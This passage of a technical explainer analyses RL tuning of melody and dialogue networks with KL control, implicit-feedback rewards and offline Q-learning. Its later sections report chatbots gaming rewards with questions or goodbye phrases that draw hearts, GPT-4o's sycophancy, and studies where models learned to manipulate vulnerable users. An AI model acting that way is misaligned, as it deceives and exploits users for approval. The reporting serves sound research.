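| Mean autocorrelation, lag 1 | −0.16 | −0.11 | −0.10 | 0.55 |
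| Mean autocorrelation, lag 2 | 0.14 | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.31 |
| Mean autocorrelation, lag 3 | −0.13 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.17 (sign uncertain) |
| Melodies that start on the tonic | 0.9% | 28.8% | 28.7% | 0.0% |
| Large leaps resolved | 77.2% | 91.1% | 90.0% | 52.2% |
| Melodies with a unique highest note | 64.7% | 56.4% | 59.4% | 37.1% |
| Melodies with a unique lowest note | 49.4% | 51.9% | 58.3% | 56.5% |
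| Notes in a motif | 5.9% | 75.7% | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Notes in a repeated motif | 0.007% | 0.11% | 0.09% | 0.01% |

The autocorrelation signs follow the Magenta post, though the ICML paper appears to give −0.17 for G at lag 3. The difference doesn't affect the comparison much, because G's values at lags 1 and 2 are well above the 0.15 threshold in both sources, while the untuned network's average autocorrelation was below it at all three lags.

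Q and Ψ improved on most rules, with similar results throughout. They left the key slightly more often than the untuned network, although a rule penalised them for it. An error rate of 1% is still low enough for a melody to sound in key. The untuned network's 0.1% may partly reflect how little it played, because a network that mostly rests or repeats a note has few chances to leave the key.

The share of melodies with a unique highest note also fell in all three tuned networks, by five to 28 percentage points. Jaques and colleagues attributed the lack of improvement to the small reward, but that could explain only no change, not a fall. Other rules probably made a unique highest note less common. For example, a melody that moves mostly in small steps stays in a narrow range and is likely to return to its highest note.

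The largest gain was in motifs, and it came partly from playing more notes. Any three pitches within the window count as a motif, so a network can raise its score just by playing faster. Mira et al. trained a network only on xotas and found that 79% of its notes belonged to motifs before any tuning. They attributed this high score to the network writing almost entirely sixteenth notes. The tuned networks' scores of around 70% to 76% therefore do not show that they had learned to develop a musical idea.

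The table has no column for the 30,000 songs. If half of the notes in real songs belong to motifs by this definition, tuning corrected a fault in the untuned network and brought it closer to the data, but if the share is 6%, tuning took the network far away from the songs. Jaques and colleagues stated in the ICML abstract that the method maintains the diversity of samples, but no row compares the melodies with each other, so a network could score well on every row with only a handful of melodies.

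### How far ahead the networks could plan

Compliance improved least for the rules that require planning. With the discount factor set to 0.5, a reward ten tokens (two and a half beats) ahead counts for about 0.1% of its value.

The reward for unique extremes arrives only at the end of the melody. After division by $c$, it is worth 6 there but only 0.006 ten tokens earlier, where it changes the odds between two notes by 0.6%. The original reward would have to be 3,072 instead of 3 to matter as much at that point as it does at the end. The short horizon is therefore probably a bigger obstacle than the size of the reward, the explanation Jaques and colleagues gave. The reward also comes only once per melody, and Mira et al. observed that rules computed more often influence the rewards more often.

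Repeating a motif is hard to learn for a similar reason. The reward comes only with the eighth token of an exact copy, and at the first token it counts for just $0.5^7$, or 0.8%, of its full value. Training therefore does little to encourage the network to begin a copy, and a single wrong token loses the whole reward. Q raised the share of notes in repeated motifs about sixteenfold, but only to one in 900. According to Mira et al., this rule works much less well than the others.

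Rules about the recent past work better under the same discount. After a leap upward, the network has the leap in memory and can earn a reward immediately by leaping back down, so it doesn't have to plan the resolution in advance. The repetition penalty is even easier because it applies to the note that breaks the rule.

The method corrected the untuned network's repetition, which a listener can hear within a bar, but the discount limited its ability to correct wandering. Wandering is a fault of whole melodies, and the rewards most relevant to it had almost no influence on earlier notes. Mira et al. said that none of the original rules addresses musical form or long-term structure. A xota has two contrasting sections, so they generated each one separately with its own rules, keeping the discount at $\gamma = 0.5$.

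A higher discount factor would give distant rewards more weight, but it would also make the values harder to learn, because each one would depend on estimates for many later tokens. Jaques and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.95$ for the molecules, where a reward ten tokens ahead keeps 60% of its value. They report the melody results only at 0.5, so it isn't known how much of the remaining wandering a longer horizon would have removed.

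### Why G did worse

The G-learning results are strange, because Ψ-learning and G-learning give the same policy when their values are exact. With G-learning, 28.7% of notes were out of key, compared with about 42% if pitches were chosen at random, since 15 of the 36 available pitches lie outside any one major key. The G-learning network also resolved fewer leaps than the untuned network and never started on the tonic.

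Jaques and colleagues described G's melodies as energetic and chaotic, with runs of repeated notes. The 0.03% in the table is compatible with this description because it includes only repetition past the limit. G could play one note four times, then another four times, without raising that figure. G's autocorrelation of 0.55 at lag 1 fits such a pattern.

They attributed the runs to G's policy, which multiplies the learned values by the prior's probabilities, and the prior strongly favours repeats. But the prior is also a factor in Ψ's policy, because the Ψ-values include $\log p(a|s)$. If multiplying by the prior were enough to cause the runs, Ψ should have produced them too.

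One possible explanation, inferred here and not tested by Jaques and colleagues, is that G started from the trained weights, so its first policy counts the prior twice. Training should gradually remove the extra copy, because the G-learning target doesn't include $\log p(a|s)$ for the chosen note. The speed depends on how often training visits each state and tries each note. After 3,000,000 steps, little of the extra copy should remain in common states, so this may explain only part of the difference.

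Counting the prior twice also fails to explain the wrong notes. The untuned network played only 0.1% of its notes out of key, and doubling its influence should make such notes rarer. G's learned values must have favoured some out-of-key notes, perhaps because the values were poor estimates. The prior's tendency to repeat notes could then have made G more likely to play a wrong note again. Setting the G-network's output weights to zero before tuning, so that its first policy equals the prior exactly, would be an easy way to test the role of the starting point.

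### Did the networks keep what they had learned?

Jaques and colleagues checked whether the tuned networks had kept information from the songs by sampling 100 melodies from each one every 100,000 steps and averaging the log-probabilities that the Reward RNN gave to the notes. They compared the results with those of a network tuned only on the music rules. As the networks learned the rules, $\log p$ fell from its starting level in all of them. It fell to −3.65 in the rules-only network but stayed higher in Q, Ψ and G, and was highest in G. Jaques and colleagues concluded that these three had kept information about the data.

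These networks were trained partly to increase $\log p$, so they should score higher on it than a network that wasn't. Q and Ψ received $\log p$ directly in their training targets, and G received it through its policy and the sum over next tokens. The result therefore isn't independent evidence that the melodies kept the qualities of songs. It does show that the rule rewards hadn't completely overridden the prior, which was a real possibility with penalties as large as 100.

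The comparison is also easy to pass. Jaques and colleagues noted that −3.65 corresponds to an average probability of about 0.026, and called the rules-only network "essentially a random policy" over the 38 tokens, as judged by the Reward RNN. But −3.65 by itself doesn't show that the network's choices were random. Uniform random choice scores $\log(1/38)$, or −3.64, only if the Reward RNN also spreads its probability uniformly, and otherwise it scores lower. For example, if the Reward RNN gave 0.78 to one token and divided the rest equally among the other 37, random choice would score about −5.0. The exact figure is unknown, because the Reward RNN may well spread its probability more evenly when given the odd melodies of a rules-only network.

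Different melodies can also have the same average log probability. The average is −3.65 if the Reward RNN assigns every note a probability of 0.026, and also if it assigns 0.9 to half of the notes and 0.00075 to the other half. In the second case, half of the notes follow what the Reward RNN learned from songs, and the rest are very unlikely under it.

Real songs are a more useful reference point. Their average was about −0.25, which is the held-out log perplexity with its sign reversed. A tuned network could fall most of the way from −0.25 to the rules-only network's −3.65 and still beat it, so it matters how far each one fell. Jaques and colleagues plotted the tuned networks' averages but gave a number only for the rules-only network.

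G is the clearest reason to distrust $\log p$ as a measure of musical knowledge. It had the highest $\log p$ of the tuned networks but moved furthest from the untuned network in staying in key and resolving leaps, both of which the untuned network had learned from songs. Jaques and colleagues saw G as a compromise that obeyed the rules somewhat less in return for more probable notes. This fits the two averages, but a network that puts a quarter of a melody's notes out of key has not kept what it learned about keys from songs. Its high $\log p$ more likely came from repeated and held notes, to which the prior assigns high probability whatever the pitch.

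A larger $c$ also gave all three methods a higher $\log p$, but the authors found the melodies less pleasing. Staying closer to the untuned network brought back some of its faults. They chose $c = 0.5$ because it sounded best to them, deliberately giving up part of what the untuned network had learned.

Their one example of retention that doesn't depend on $\log p$ is a melody by Q that ends in what they called a "seemingly familiar riff". The riff may be a trace of the songs, but a rules-only network also starts from the trained weights and might produce one too.

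In Mira et al., tuning damaged something that a network had learned from data. Before tuning, 79% of the notes their xota network wrote belonged to motifs. This share fell sharply after tuning, even under the original nine rules, one of which rewards motifs. They had kept the same discount and the same weighting of the rule rewards. They attributed the fall to slower notes in the tuned melodies. This explanation makes sense for their own rules, which reward slow notes in one section, but none of the nine original rules concerns note length. The reward included the frozen copy throughout, but this did not prevent the loss.

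The same experiments show that the outcome depends heavily on the untuned network. Mira et al. compared three: one released by Magenta, one trained only on xotas, and the released network with further training on xotas. Before tuning, all three scored close to the maximum on avoiding repetition, far better than the 63.3% of repeated notes in the original experiment would suggest. The released network may not have been the one that Jaques and colleagues used, and the tests may have measured repetition or chosen notes differently. Either way, not every melody network of this type repeated notes excessively. Tuning with the original rules raised the released network's average rule score by about 13 points out of 100 and the retrained network's by about 5, so there was much less to correct in the retrained network.

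An early attempt by Mira et al. failed in the opposite way. They trained a network on xotas for 20,000 steps, and its predictions became so confident that tuning couldn't make it follow the rules. They solved this by stopping training at the step with the best accuracy on held-out pieces, which was step 1,351 for the xota network. The penalty for departing from a very confident prior is large even when $c$ doesn't change, so $c$ alone doesn't determine how much a tuned network keeps of what it learned.

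A better test of retention would use a property that no rule rewards, such as note lengths. Only the frozen copy or the starting weights could preserve these, although the motif rule does encourage more notes. One could compare the distribution of note lengths across the songs, the tuned networks' melodies and the rules-only network's melodies. One could also score the melodies with a second network trained on different songs, since the tuned networks never received its probabilities as a reward. The simplest improvement would have been to include the rules-only network in the table of rule statistics. It appears only in the plots of $\log p$ and task reward, so readers cannot tell which properties of the other three networks came from the frozen copy.

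### What listeners preferred

Jaques and colleagues recruited listeners through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Listeners heard two randomly selected melodies and rated their preference between them on a scale. The ratings differed clearly between the four networks on a Kruskal–Wallis test, which checks whether several groups of ratings could come from the same distribution ($\chi^2(3) = 109.48$, $p < 0.001$). In follow-up tests, Q, Ψ and G were each rated higher than the untuned network ($p < 0.001$). Q and Ψ were rated higher than G and did not differ significantly from each other.

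The paper reports 192 ratings in total and 92 comparisons for each network, but 192 comparisons between two of four networks would give each network 96. The statistical test also assumes that the four groups of ratings are independent, but they aren't, because each comparison counts in favour of one network and against another. The preference over the untuned network is probably large enough that a better analysis would still find it.

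The tie between Q and Ψ is less informative. If the pairs were spread evenly, the two networks were compared only about 32 times, too few to rule out a modest preference. The main advantage that theory predicts for Ψ is that its entropy term should produce a more varied set of melodies, but listeners couldn't judge variety from one melody per network.

The untuned network was a weak baseline. Jaques and colleagues described its melodies as usually dull and sometimes discordant, with frequent rests and repeated notes. Simply forbidding a fifth repeat whenever the network chose a note would have removed its most obvious fault without any reinforcement learning. Listeners might have preferred that version to the untuned network too, but the study didn't include it.

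Jaques and colleagues said that the melodies didn't approach the work of human composers. They called the study a proof of concept that partial knowledge of a subject can give a network's output more structure. They attributed the melodies' remaining simplicity to the rules and to an encoding that can't express dynamics. *MusicRL* (2024), a paper on tuning music generators with human preferences, describes rewards based on such rules as limited to specific types of music and says that they "only partially align with human preferences".

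If the rules only partly capture what people enjoy, what the networks learned from songs should matter a great deal to listeners. A direct test would have listeners compare Q or Ψ with the network tuned on the rules alone. Jaques and colleagues had trained that network but didn't include it in the listener study, so the ratings can't distinguish between a preference for patterns kept from songs and a preference for fewer repeated notes.

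## How were people's reactions in chat turned into rewards for a dialogue network?

Casual conversation has no textbook of rules like the one that supplied the melody rewards, so Jaques and her co-authors computed their chatbots' rewards from recorded chats with people. A bot's message scored higher if the user replied cheerfully, wrote a long reply or laughed. The researchers called these signals implicit because users didn't have to press a button or fill in a form.

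### The platform and the recorded chats

The project began with a problem in how chatbots were evaluated. Researchers usually showed raters a fixed snippet of conversation and asked which of two replies was better. Ghandeharioun, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Approximating Interactive Human Evaluation with Self-Play for Open-Domain Dialog Systems*, objected that this test misses a bot that keeps giving the same reply. "I'm sorry" is a sensible answer to "you're weird", but in a live chat one bot had also apologised in the turn before. The raters also barely agreed with each other, with a median agreement of 0.18 for bots trained on film dialogue and 0.12 for bots trained on Reddit, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

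Ghandeharioun, Jaques and their co-authors built neural.chat, a website where people could talk freely with a bot. Users could vote each of its messages up or down. After at least three turns, they rated the bot on seven-point scales for quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy.

The first study compared twelve bots, half trained on a standard collection of film dialogue and half on 109,000 conversations from a Reddit forum for casual chat. All were hierarchical recurrent networks, in which one network reads each message word by word, a second updates once per message to keep track of the conversation, and a third writes the reply. Six of the twelve also learned to predict the emotion and meaning of each message. Both this extra training and the Reddit data improved the ratings, but no bot averaged more than 2.9 out of 7 for quality.

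For *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) put more than 40 bots on the site and recorded 14,232 exchanges over several months, each a user's message and a bot's response. For *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) had 46,061 exchanges. They removed one-character replies, profanity and invalid inputs so that the tuned bots wouldn't learn from them, which left 45,179. They didn't release the conversations, because users had mentioned their names, ages and locations.

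These recordings are a narrow sample of human reactions because the bots were mostly poor and the users were paid task workers in the United States. Jaques and colleagues recommended collecting more representative conversations before using the method in a real product.

### Measures first built for evaluation

Most of the 2019 rewards started out as a cheap substitute for human raters. Ghandeharioun and colleagues took ideas from the psychology of conversation, such as the role of laughter in building solidarity and of questions in showing that one is listening. They turned these into automatic measures $M_i$ and fitted a weighted sum to the human ratings:

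$$M_H = M_0 + \sum_i \lambda_i M_i.$$

To test the weighted sum $M_H$ on a bot, they fitted the weights without that bot's conversations. They then had the bot talk to itself for 100 conversations of ten turns each and computed $M_H$ on the transcripts. Across bots, $M_H$ correlated above 0.7 with human quality ratings, while earlier automatic measures stayed below 0.5. With only twelve bots, though, a correlation of 0.7 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.9.

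They also compared the 100 best-rated conversations with the 100 worst. In the best ones, users wrote more words and expressed more positive sentiment, and the bot's responses stayed closer in meaning to the user's messages. Many users left soon after expressing negative sentiment.

A measure that separates good bots from bad ones may stop doing so once a bot trains on it. Ghandeharioun and colleagues thought the full sum would be hard to exploit in a realistic conversation because its parts conflict, but they advised caution about optimising it, or any of its parts, on self-play. Making consecutive messages extremely similar, or constantly asking questions, could make the bot's responses less diverse. For training on the sum, they suggested computing it on conversations with a different or fixed bot, or adding a second network that penalises unrealistic dialogue.

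### The seven rewards of 2019

Jaques and colleagues computed their rewards from real conversations instead of self-play. The total reward was a weighted sum of seven parts.

| Reward | How it was computed | Weight | Needs the user's reply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 0.5 for a question word in the bot's message, plus 0.5 for a question mark | 0.157 | No |
| Laughter | Number of times "ha" occurs in the user's reply | 0.153 | Yes |
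| Words elicited | Number of words in the user's reply | 0.148 | Yes |
| Sentiment | Weighted sum of emoji probabilities for the user's reply | 0.142 | Yes |
| Sentiment transition | Whether the most positive point of the chat came after the most negative | 0.142 | Yes |
| Semantic similarity | Closeness in meaning of the user's message and the bot's response | 0.138 | No |
| Conversation length | $\gamma^{N-n}N$ for message $n$ of a conversation with $N$ turns | 0.120 | Yes |

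The sentiment score came from DeepMoji, a network trained on Twitter posts to predict which emojis they contained. For a reply $u$, it gives a probability $p_i(u)$ to each of 64 common emojis. Jaques and colleagues set a weight $w_i$ for each emoji by hand, positive for happy ones and negative for unhappy ones, and used

$$r_{\text{sentiment}}(u) = \sum_{i=1}^{64} w_i\,p_i(u).$$

The semantic similarity reward was meant to keep the bot on topic, which the untuned bots struggled to do for more than a few messages. A second network turned each sentence into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings had similar embeddings. The reward penalised the distance between the embeddings of the user's and the bot's sentences.

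The seven rewards may have had unequal influence even though their weights are nearly equal. A question can contribute at most 0.157 to the total, while a ten-word reply contributes 1.48, more than nine times as much, if the word count is not rescaled. The published formula includes no rescaling, so either the program rescaled the rewards in a separate step or the word count dominated the total in many exchanges.

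With the discount of $\gamma = 0.5$ that Jaques and colleagues used in training, the formula for conversation length gives nearly all the credit for a long conversation to the messages just before the user left, although the earlier ones kept the user there. In a ten-turn conversation, the ninth message earns 5, the fifth earns 0.31 and the first earns 0.02. The platform also required at least three turns before a rating, so the length of a short chat is a poor measure of enjoyment.

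Counting "ha" to detect laughter can produce false matches, since "what", "that" and "have" all contain it. Jaques and colleagues described laughter as extremely rare in their tests, which suggests that their program somehow excluded such words. Even a correct count doesn't show whether a user laughed at a joke or at nonsense.

### What a bot could earn by itself

Jaques and colleagues acknowledged that a bot can easily exploit the question reward. It gets the full reward for saying "What?", regardless of what the user says before or after. The researchers grouped the other six rewards as the implicit human reward because these depend on positive responses from a person.

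Semantic similarity, as they define it, doesn't really belong in that group. It compares the bot's response with the user's preceding message, so the user's next reply has no effect on the score, and a bot could score well by repeating the user's words. Removing it leaves five rewards that depend on the user's reaction, with about 70% of the total weight.

A bot can game those five too, but only by getting a person to behave differently. This is harder to learn from recorded chats, because the network has to infer which kinds of message drew laughter or long replies.

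### Screening 30 candidates against votes

The 2019 rewards were guesses based on earlier research. For the 2020 paper, Jaques and colleagues computed 30 candidate rewards and checked them against the votes on the site. They converted each candidate to z-scores (distance from the average in standard deviations) and compared the mean scores for messages with upvotes, downvotes and no vote.

Upvoted messages did not score higher on conversation length or specificity. Specificity measures how rare a message's words are, and earlier studies had recommended it as a way to make replies less vague. Length may have failed partly because its formula gives the highest scores to messages near the end of a conversation, and people often leave after a bad message. The researchers also didn't list the number of words in the user's reply among the measures that tracked votes, and they dropped it along with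 length and the sentiment transition.

They kept eight rewards. User sentiment, user laughter (now including "lol"), bot sentiment and bot questions had a weight of 0.10 each, and the other four had 0.15 each. Two of those four measured similarity, one using shared words and the other using sentence embeddings from a newer network. The last two penalised the bot for repeating words within a message or a conversation, ignoring common words such as "the".

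The final reward includes bot questions but not bot laughter, which is puzzling because the paper's appendix lists bot laughter, and not bot questions, among the measures that tracked votes. The weights were also partly a matter of taste, since Jaques and colleagues tried three sets and chose between them by chatting with the resulting bots.

After the screening, far less of the reward depended on how people reacted.

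| What the reward depends on | Share of weight in 2019 | Share of weight in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| The user's reply, or whether the chat continued | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| The bot's response compared with the user's previous message | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| The bot's own words | 0.16 | 0.50 |

Human reactions still shaped the 2020 reward, since votes had guided the selection. But after that, a bot could earn the rewards that carried 80% of the weight without any response from the user. The screening also showed only that a feature was more common in messages people liked. If a better bot happened to write more cheerfully, its upvotes would make cheerfulness look valuable even if users liked the bot for staying on topic.

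### Why not train on the votes?

Votes are a more direct sign of approval than a count of "ha", but Jaques and colleagues argued that votes are too rare to train on. Users had to interrupt the chat to vote, and few did so often, even though the instructions asked them to. An implicit reward needs no extra effort from the user and gives a score for almost every exchange. Researchers can also invent a new reward after the conversations and compute it from the same recordings. In 2019 a bot trained only on votes received lower ratings than one trained on user sentiment.

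Explicit feedback is also rare on Meta's chatbot, a much larger service. Users can attach a heart, called a Love Reaction, to any message, but *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of messages receive one. At that rate, the 45,179 exchanges from neural.chat would have contained about 45 hearts. Meta could still train on hearts because it had enough traffic to build a dataset of a million labelled examples, 10% of them positive.

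Votes can therefore be good enough to choose among 30 measures but too sparse to teach a network which of 20,000 words to write next. This makes the 2020 procedure more reasonable than it may seem, though it still depends on votes being a good standard.

A more basic objection is that people can be pleased by a bad answer. Someone who announces a reckless plan may thank a bot that encourages it and argue with one that points out the risk. The sentiment, laughter and transition rewards would all tend to favour the encouragement. Jaques and colleagues acknowledged the general problem, writing in 2019 that the rewards were "not a perfect proxy" for human judgments of quality, and in 2020 that the question of what to optimise remained open.

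### What larger experiments found

The closest later test of the same signals, *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2023), used 3.1 million messages from BlenderBot, Meta's public chatbot. The researchers trained classifiers to predict how a user would react to a message, then had BlenderBot write 20 candidate replies and chose the one a classifier scored highest. They used no reinforcement learning, so the effect of the signal is easier to see.

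| Signal used to choose the reply | Lead over the ordinary bot with human judges | Controversial replies | Unfriendly replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary bot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| User replies at all | −1.0 points | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| User writes at least 20 words | +12.0 points | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| User sounds positive and writes at least 5 words | +6.5 points | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| User sounds joyful and writes at least 5 words | +9.5 points | 8.5% | 6.0% |

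The signal closest to conversation length, whether the user replied, gave no improvement and made the bot more controversial. Pang and colleagues suggested the bot may provoke people into answering. This agrees with the decision to drop length in 2020. The result for long replies fits the vote screening less well, because human judges preferred the replies chosen by that signal, although more of them were unfriendly. Which signals work probably depends on the bot and its users.

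Positive sentiment and joy were better signals, but Pang and colleagues warned that fewer controversial replies could mean less discussion of serious matters. They found that their sentiment and emotion classifiers were less reliable on very short messages, and they counted a reaction as positive only if the message had at least five words. The neural.chat rewards had no minimum message length.

Han and colleagues trained their chatbot directly on predicted hearts. Before this training, the predictor's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the real rate of hearts across ten versions of the chatbot that had not trained on it. They then added the predictor to existing rewards for helpfulness and safety, with a KL penalty toward the starting model. In a live test, a small weight on predicted hearts raised the real rate by 9.7%, and a larger weight raised it by 28%.

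Users did send more hearts, so the predictor had succeeded at its own task. But scores for helpfulness and safety fell, and helpfulness fell further with the larger weight. The predictor also penalised justified refusals, since people seldom send a heart to a bot that turns them down. With too much emphasis on hearts, the model began closing its messages with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!". People often send a heart to end a conversation warmly, and the model had learned to write goodbyes that prompted one.

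### When users reward agreement

OpenAI had a related problem in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28.

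The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that votes can favour agreeable answers. Because several changes were made at once, the episode can't show how much of the effect came from the votes. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

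Before the release, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it. More feedback from users would not have helped, since their approval was part of the problem.

The episode also weakens the 2020 screening, in which Jaques and colleagues judged implicit rewards against votes. If people tend to upvote agreement, this screening will select rewards that favour agreement, even when those rewards are computed from something other than votes.

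Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on human preferences makes a model agree more. The direction of the change depends on the covariance, under the model before tuning, between endorsing the user's belief and the reward. For the KL-control policy, which is proportional to $p\,e^{r/c}$, this is easy to derive. If the prior agrees with the user in a share $q$ of its replies, and agreeing replies earn $\Delta$ more on average, then for large $c$ the share changes by about

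$$\frac{q(1-q)\,\Delta}{c}.$$

If the prior agrees half of the time and $\Delta = 0.2$, the share of agreeing replies rises from 50% to 52.5% at $c = 2$, the value used for the neural.chat bots. At $c = 0.1$, it rises to about 88% if all replies of each kind earn the same reward. A slight preference for agreement in the data can become a strong tendency to agree when the reward has a large weight. Shapira and colleagues proposed subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to prevent the increase.

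An average can also hide what happens to particular people. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom were vulnerable to manipulation. Even when only 2% were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else, which would barely affect an overall satisfaction score.

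Williams and Carroll's models could recognise and target vulnerable users. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026), a paper on training models for empathy, reproduced this targeting but argued that a user's wish for validation is usually hidden from the model. In theory, training then optimises an average over kinds of user, so people who would prefer an honest answer may receive more validation too. The neural.chat networks did take the preceding conversation as input, but some 14,000 exchanges from weak bots were probably too few for them to learn to treat users differently.

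Sycophancy may not come only from training on people's reactions. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites one study that found it in models with no feedback training and another that did not find it in OpenAI's untuned models. If a prior is already sycophantic, a KL penalty toward it will tend to preserve the sycophancy, just as a penalty toward the untuned melody network favoured repeated notes.

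## Why does Q-learning fail on recorded conversations, and how does a pretrained prior help?

Jaques and colleagues assigned rewards to the recorded messages, then trained the bot on those recordings alone, so it did not talk to people until training was over. They chose offline reinforcement learning for safety. A bot that learns live from strangers may pick up abusive language, and they cited a Microsoft chatbot that the company deleted in 2016 after it began praising Hitler within a day. Offline training lets designers test a bot before they release it.

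Q-learning can in principle learn from recorded conversations, because it can use any record of states, actions and rewards, whoever chose the actions. But Batch Q, a comparison bot that used ordinary Q-learning with no KL penalty, began to write things like "where did you say to me?", which appear nowhere in the recordings.

### How a wrong value survives

Suppose the bot has written "i love" and four words could come next, each with a true value of 1.0. The network estimates 1.4 for "where", 1.1 for "music", 0.8 for "dogs" and 0.7 for "you". These estimates are right on average, but Q-learning takes the maximum, 1.4, as the value of the state. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the target for the previous word, "love", is then 0.2 too high. The next update passes part of that error to "i", and later updates pass part of it to earlier words in the conversation.

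A bot that learned live would now write "i love where", receive about 1.0, and lower its estimate. Overestimates are even useful there, because they lead the bot to try things it knows little about. But if the recordings contain only "music" and "dogs" after this opening, training can correct only those two values. The estimate of 1.4 for "where" stays, and every later update to "love" uses it.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named this problem extrapolation error. They demonstrated it on a simulated hopping robot with DDPG, a relative of Q-learning for continuous actions. In one experiment, two copies of the algorithm learned simultaneously from the same data, but only one controlled the robot. The other performed much worse in every trial. In another experiment, DDPG learned from a million steps by an expert, but it soon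 chose actions the expert never took, and its value estimates diverged. Good data didn't prevent this because an expert's data doesn't include what happens after a bad action.

Errors in the estimated values do harm when they are uneven, and with sparse data they are very uneven. *Averaged-DQN* (2016) points out that an error that raised every value equally would do no harm, because the ranking of actions would stay the same.

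Jaques and colleagues attributed Batch Q's odd phrases to extrapolation error. They also used the transcript containing those phrases to illustrate reward exploitation, because the reward favoured questions and the bot produced little else. One transcript isn't enough to separate the two causes, because wrong value estimates can produce degenerate text even when the reward has no flaw.

### What a vocabulary of 20,000 words changes

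A typical game gives the player about eight actions, while the chatbots chose each word from a vocabulary of 20,000. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) quotes a classic limit on the resulting error. If the errors are spread evenly between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, and there are $m$ actions, the maximum raises the target by at most

$$\gamma\epsilon\,\frac{m-1}{m+1}.$$

The error reaches this limit when all the actions are equally good. Before discounting, it is $0.78\epsilon$ for eight actions and almost exactly $\epsilon$ for 20,000. The difference is small because evenly spread errors cannot exceed $\epsilon$. If the errors instead follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the largest of eight averages 1.4 and the largest of 20,000 averages 4.0.

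More actions also leave less data for each one. *ADDQ* (2025) proves that for a single choice between $k$ actions, $n$ rounds of Q-learning overestimate by at least the order of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{k\log k}{n}},$$

where $\sigma$ measures the noise in the rewards. Going from eight actions to 20,000 multiplies this expression by about 110. The proof assumes a separate estimate for each action and that the learner tries all of them. A network shares what it learns between words, which reduces the noise, but a recording doesn't try every word. A long conversation history usually occurs only once in the data, so the recordings show the result of one word and the network has to extrapolate the values of the other 19,999.

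The discount limits how far the errors accumulate. If every maximum adds an error of 4.0 and $\gamma = 0.5$, the value one word back is too high by 2.0, the value before that by 3.0, and the error levels off at 4.0. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it would level off at 396. The short horizon that made planning hard in the melody experiments helped here. The protection is incomplete because a neural network's outputs share weights, so raising one value can also raise the values that its target depends on.

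The usual remedy is Double Q-learning, which selects the action with one set of values and evaluates it with another, so that an overestimate in the first set need not appear in the second. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) notes that Double DQN, the common version for neural networks, removes only part of the bias. Double Q-learning also helps little with words that the recordings lack, since both sets of values for those words are extrapolated.

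### The dialogue network and its states

The pretrained prior for the chatbots was VHRED, the Variational Hierarchical Recurrent Encoder-Decoder. Iulian Serban and colleagues introduced it in *A Hierarchical Latent Variable Encoder-Decoder Model for Generating Dialogues* (2016). It has an encoder, a context network and a decoder, the three recurrent parts common to the neural.chat bots.

VHRED adds a random vector, the latent variable, which the network samples once per message from a distribution that depends on the context. The decoder takes this sample as an input when it computes word probabilities, as *Piecewise Latent Variables for Neural Variational Text Processing* (2016) describes. The sample can set the general direction of a reply before the first word. The prior's probability for a word also depends on the sample, so a comparison of policy and prior is exact only if both use the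 same sample.

The network in the 2020 experiments had 76.6 million weights, used at most five messages of context, and generated at most 30 tokens per message.

The reinforcement learning state is the conversation so far plus the words already written in the current message. While the bot is writing, each word it picks fully determines the next state. After the last word, the user replies, the encoder processes the reply and the context network updates, so the state in which the bot starts its next message depends partly on the user. The target for the last word of a message therefore includes the value of the state that follows whatever the user happened to reply.

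A recorded conversation contains only one of the many replies that people might have given to a message. Fujimoto and colleagues list this as a separate cause of extrapolation error, because the frequencies of next states in the data don't match their true probabilities. It affects a chatbot only between messages, when the user replies, and a single odd reply can make the chatbot's message look much better or worse than it was.

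### From a message's reward to its words

Laughter or a cheerful reply is a reaction to a whole message, but the network learns word by word. The appendix to the dialogue work explains how to divide the reward for conversation length among messages. Neither the 2019 nor the 2020 version states how to assign a message's reward to its individual words.

The reward for the user's reaction could go entirely to the last word of a message and propagate back through the Bellman equation. With $\gamma = 0.5$, almost none of it would reach the first words of a long message. Giving the full reward to every word would avoid this, but a longer message would then receive the reward more times.

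Whether the reward arrives once per message or at every word affects how strongly the prior constrains the policy. With a temperature of $c = 2$ and no discounting, a reward of 1 given once multiplies the odds of a ten-word message by 1.6. Given at every word, it multiplies them by about 150, so the same temperature constrains the policy much less.

### Way Off-Policy

Jaques and colleagues called their method Way Off-Policy (WOP), because the bots that produced the data differed so much from the one they were training. It combines KL control with pessimistic value estimates. For a recorded word $a$ in state $s$, the training target is

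$$y = \log p(a|s) + \frac{r(s,a)}{c} + \gamma\log\sum_{a'}\exp\Big(\min_{i\le 5}\Psi(s',a';\theta^-,d_i)\Big),$$

where each $d_i$ is a random pattern of disabled units in the target network.

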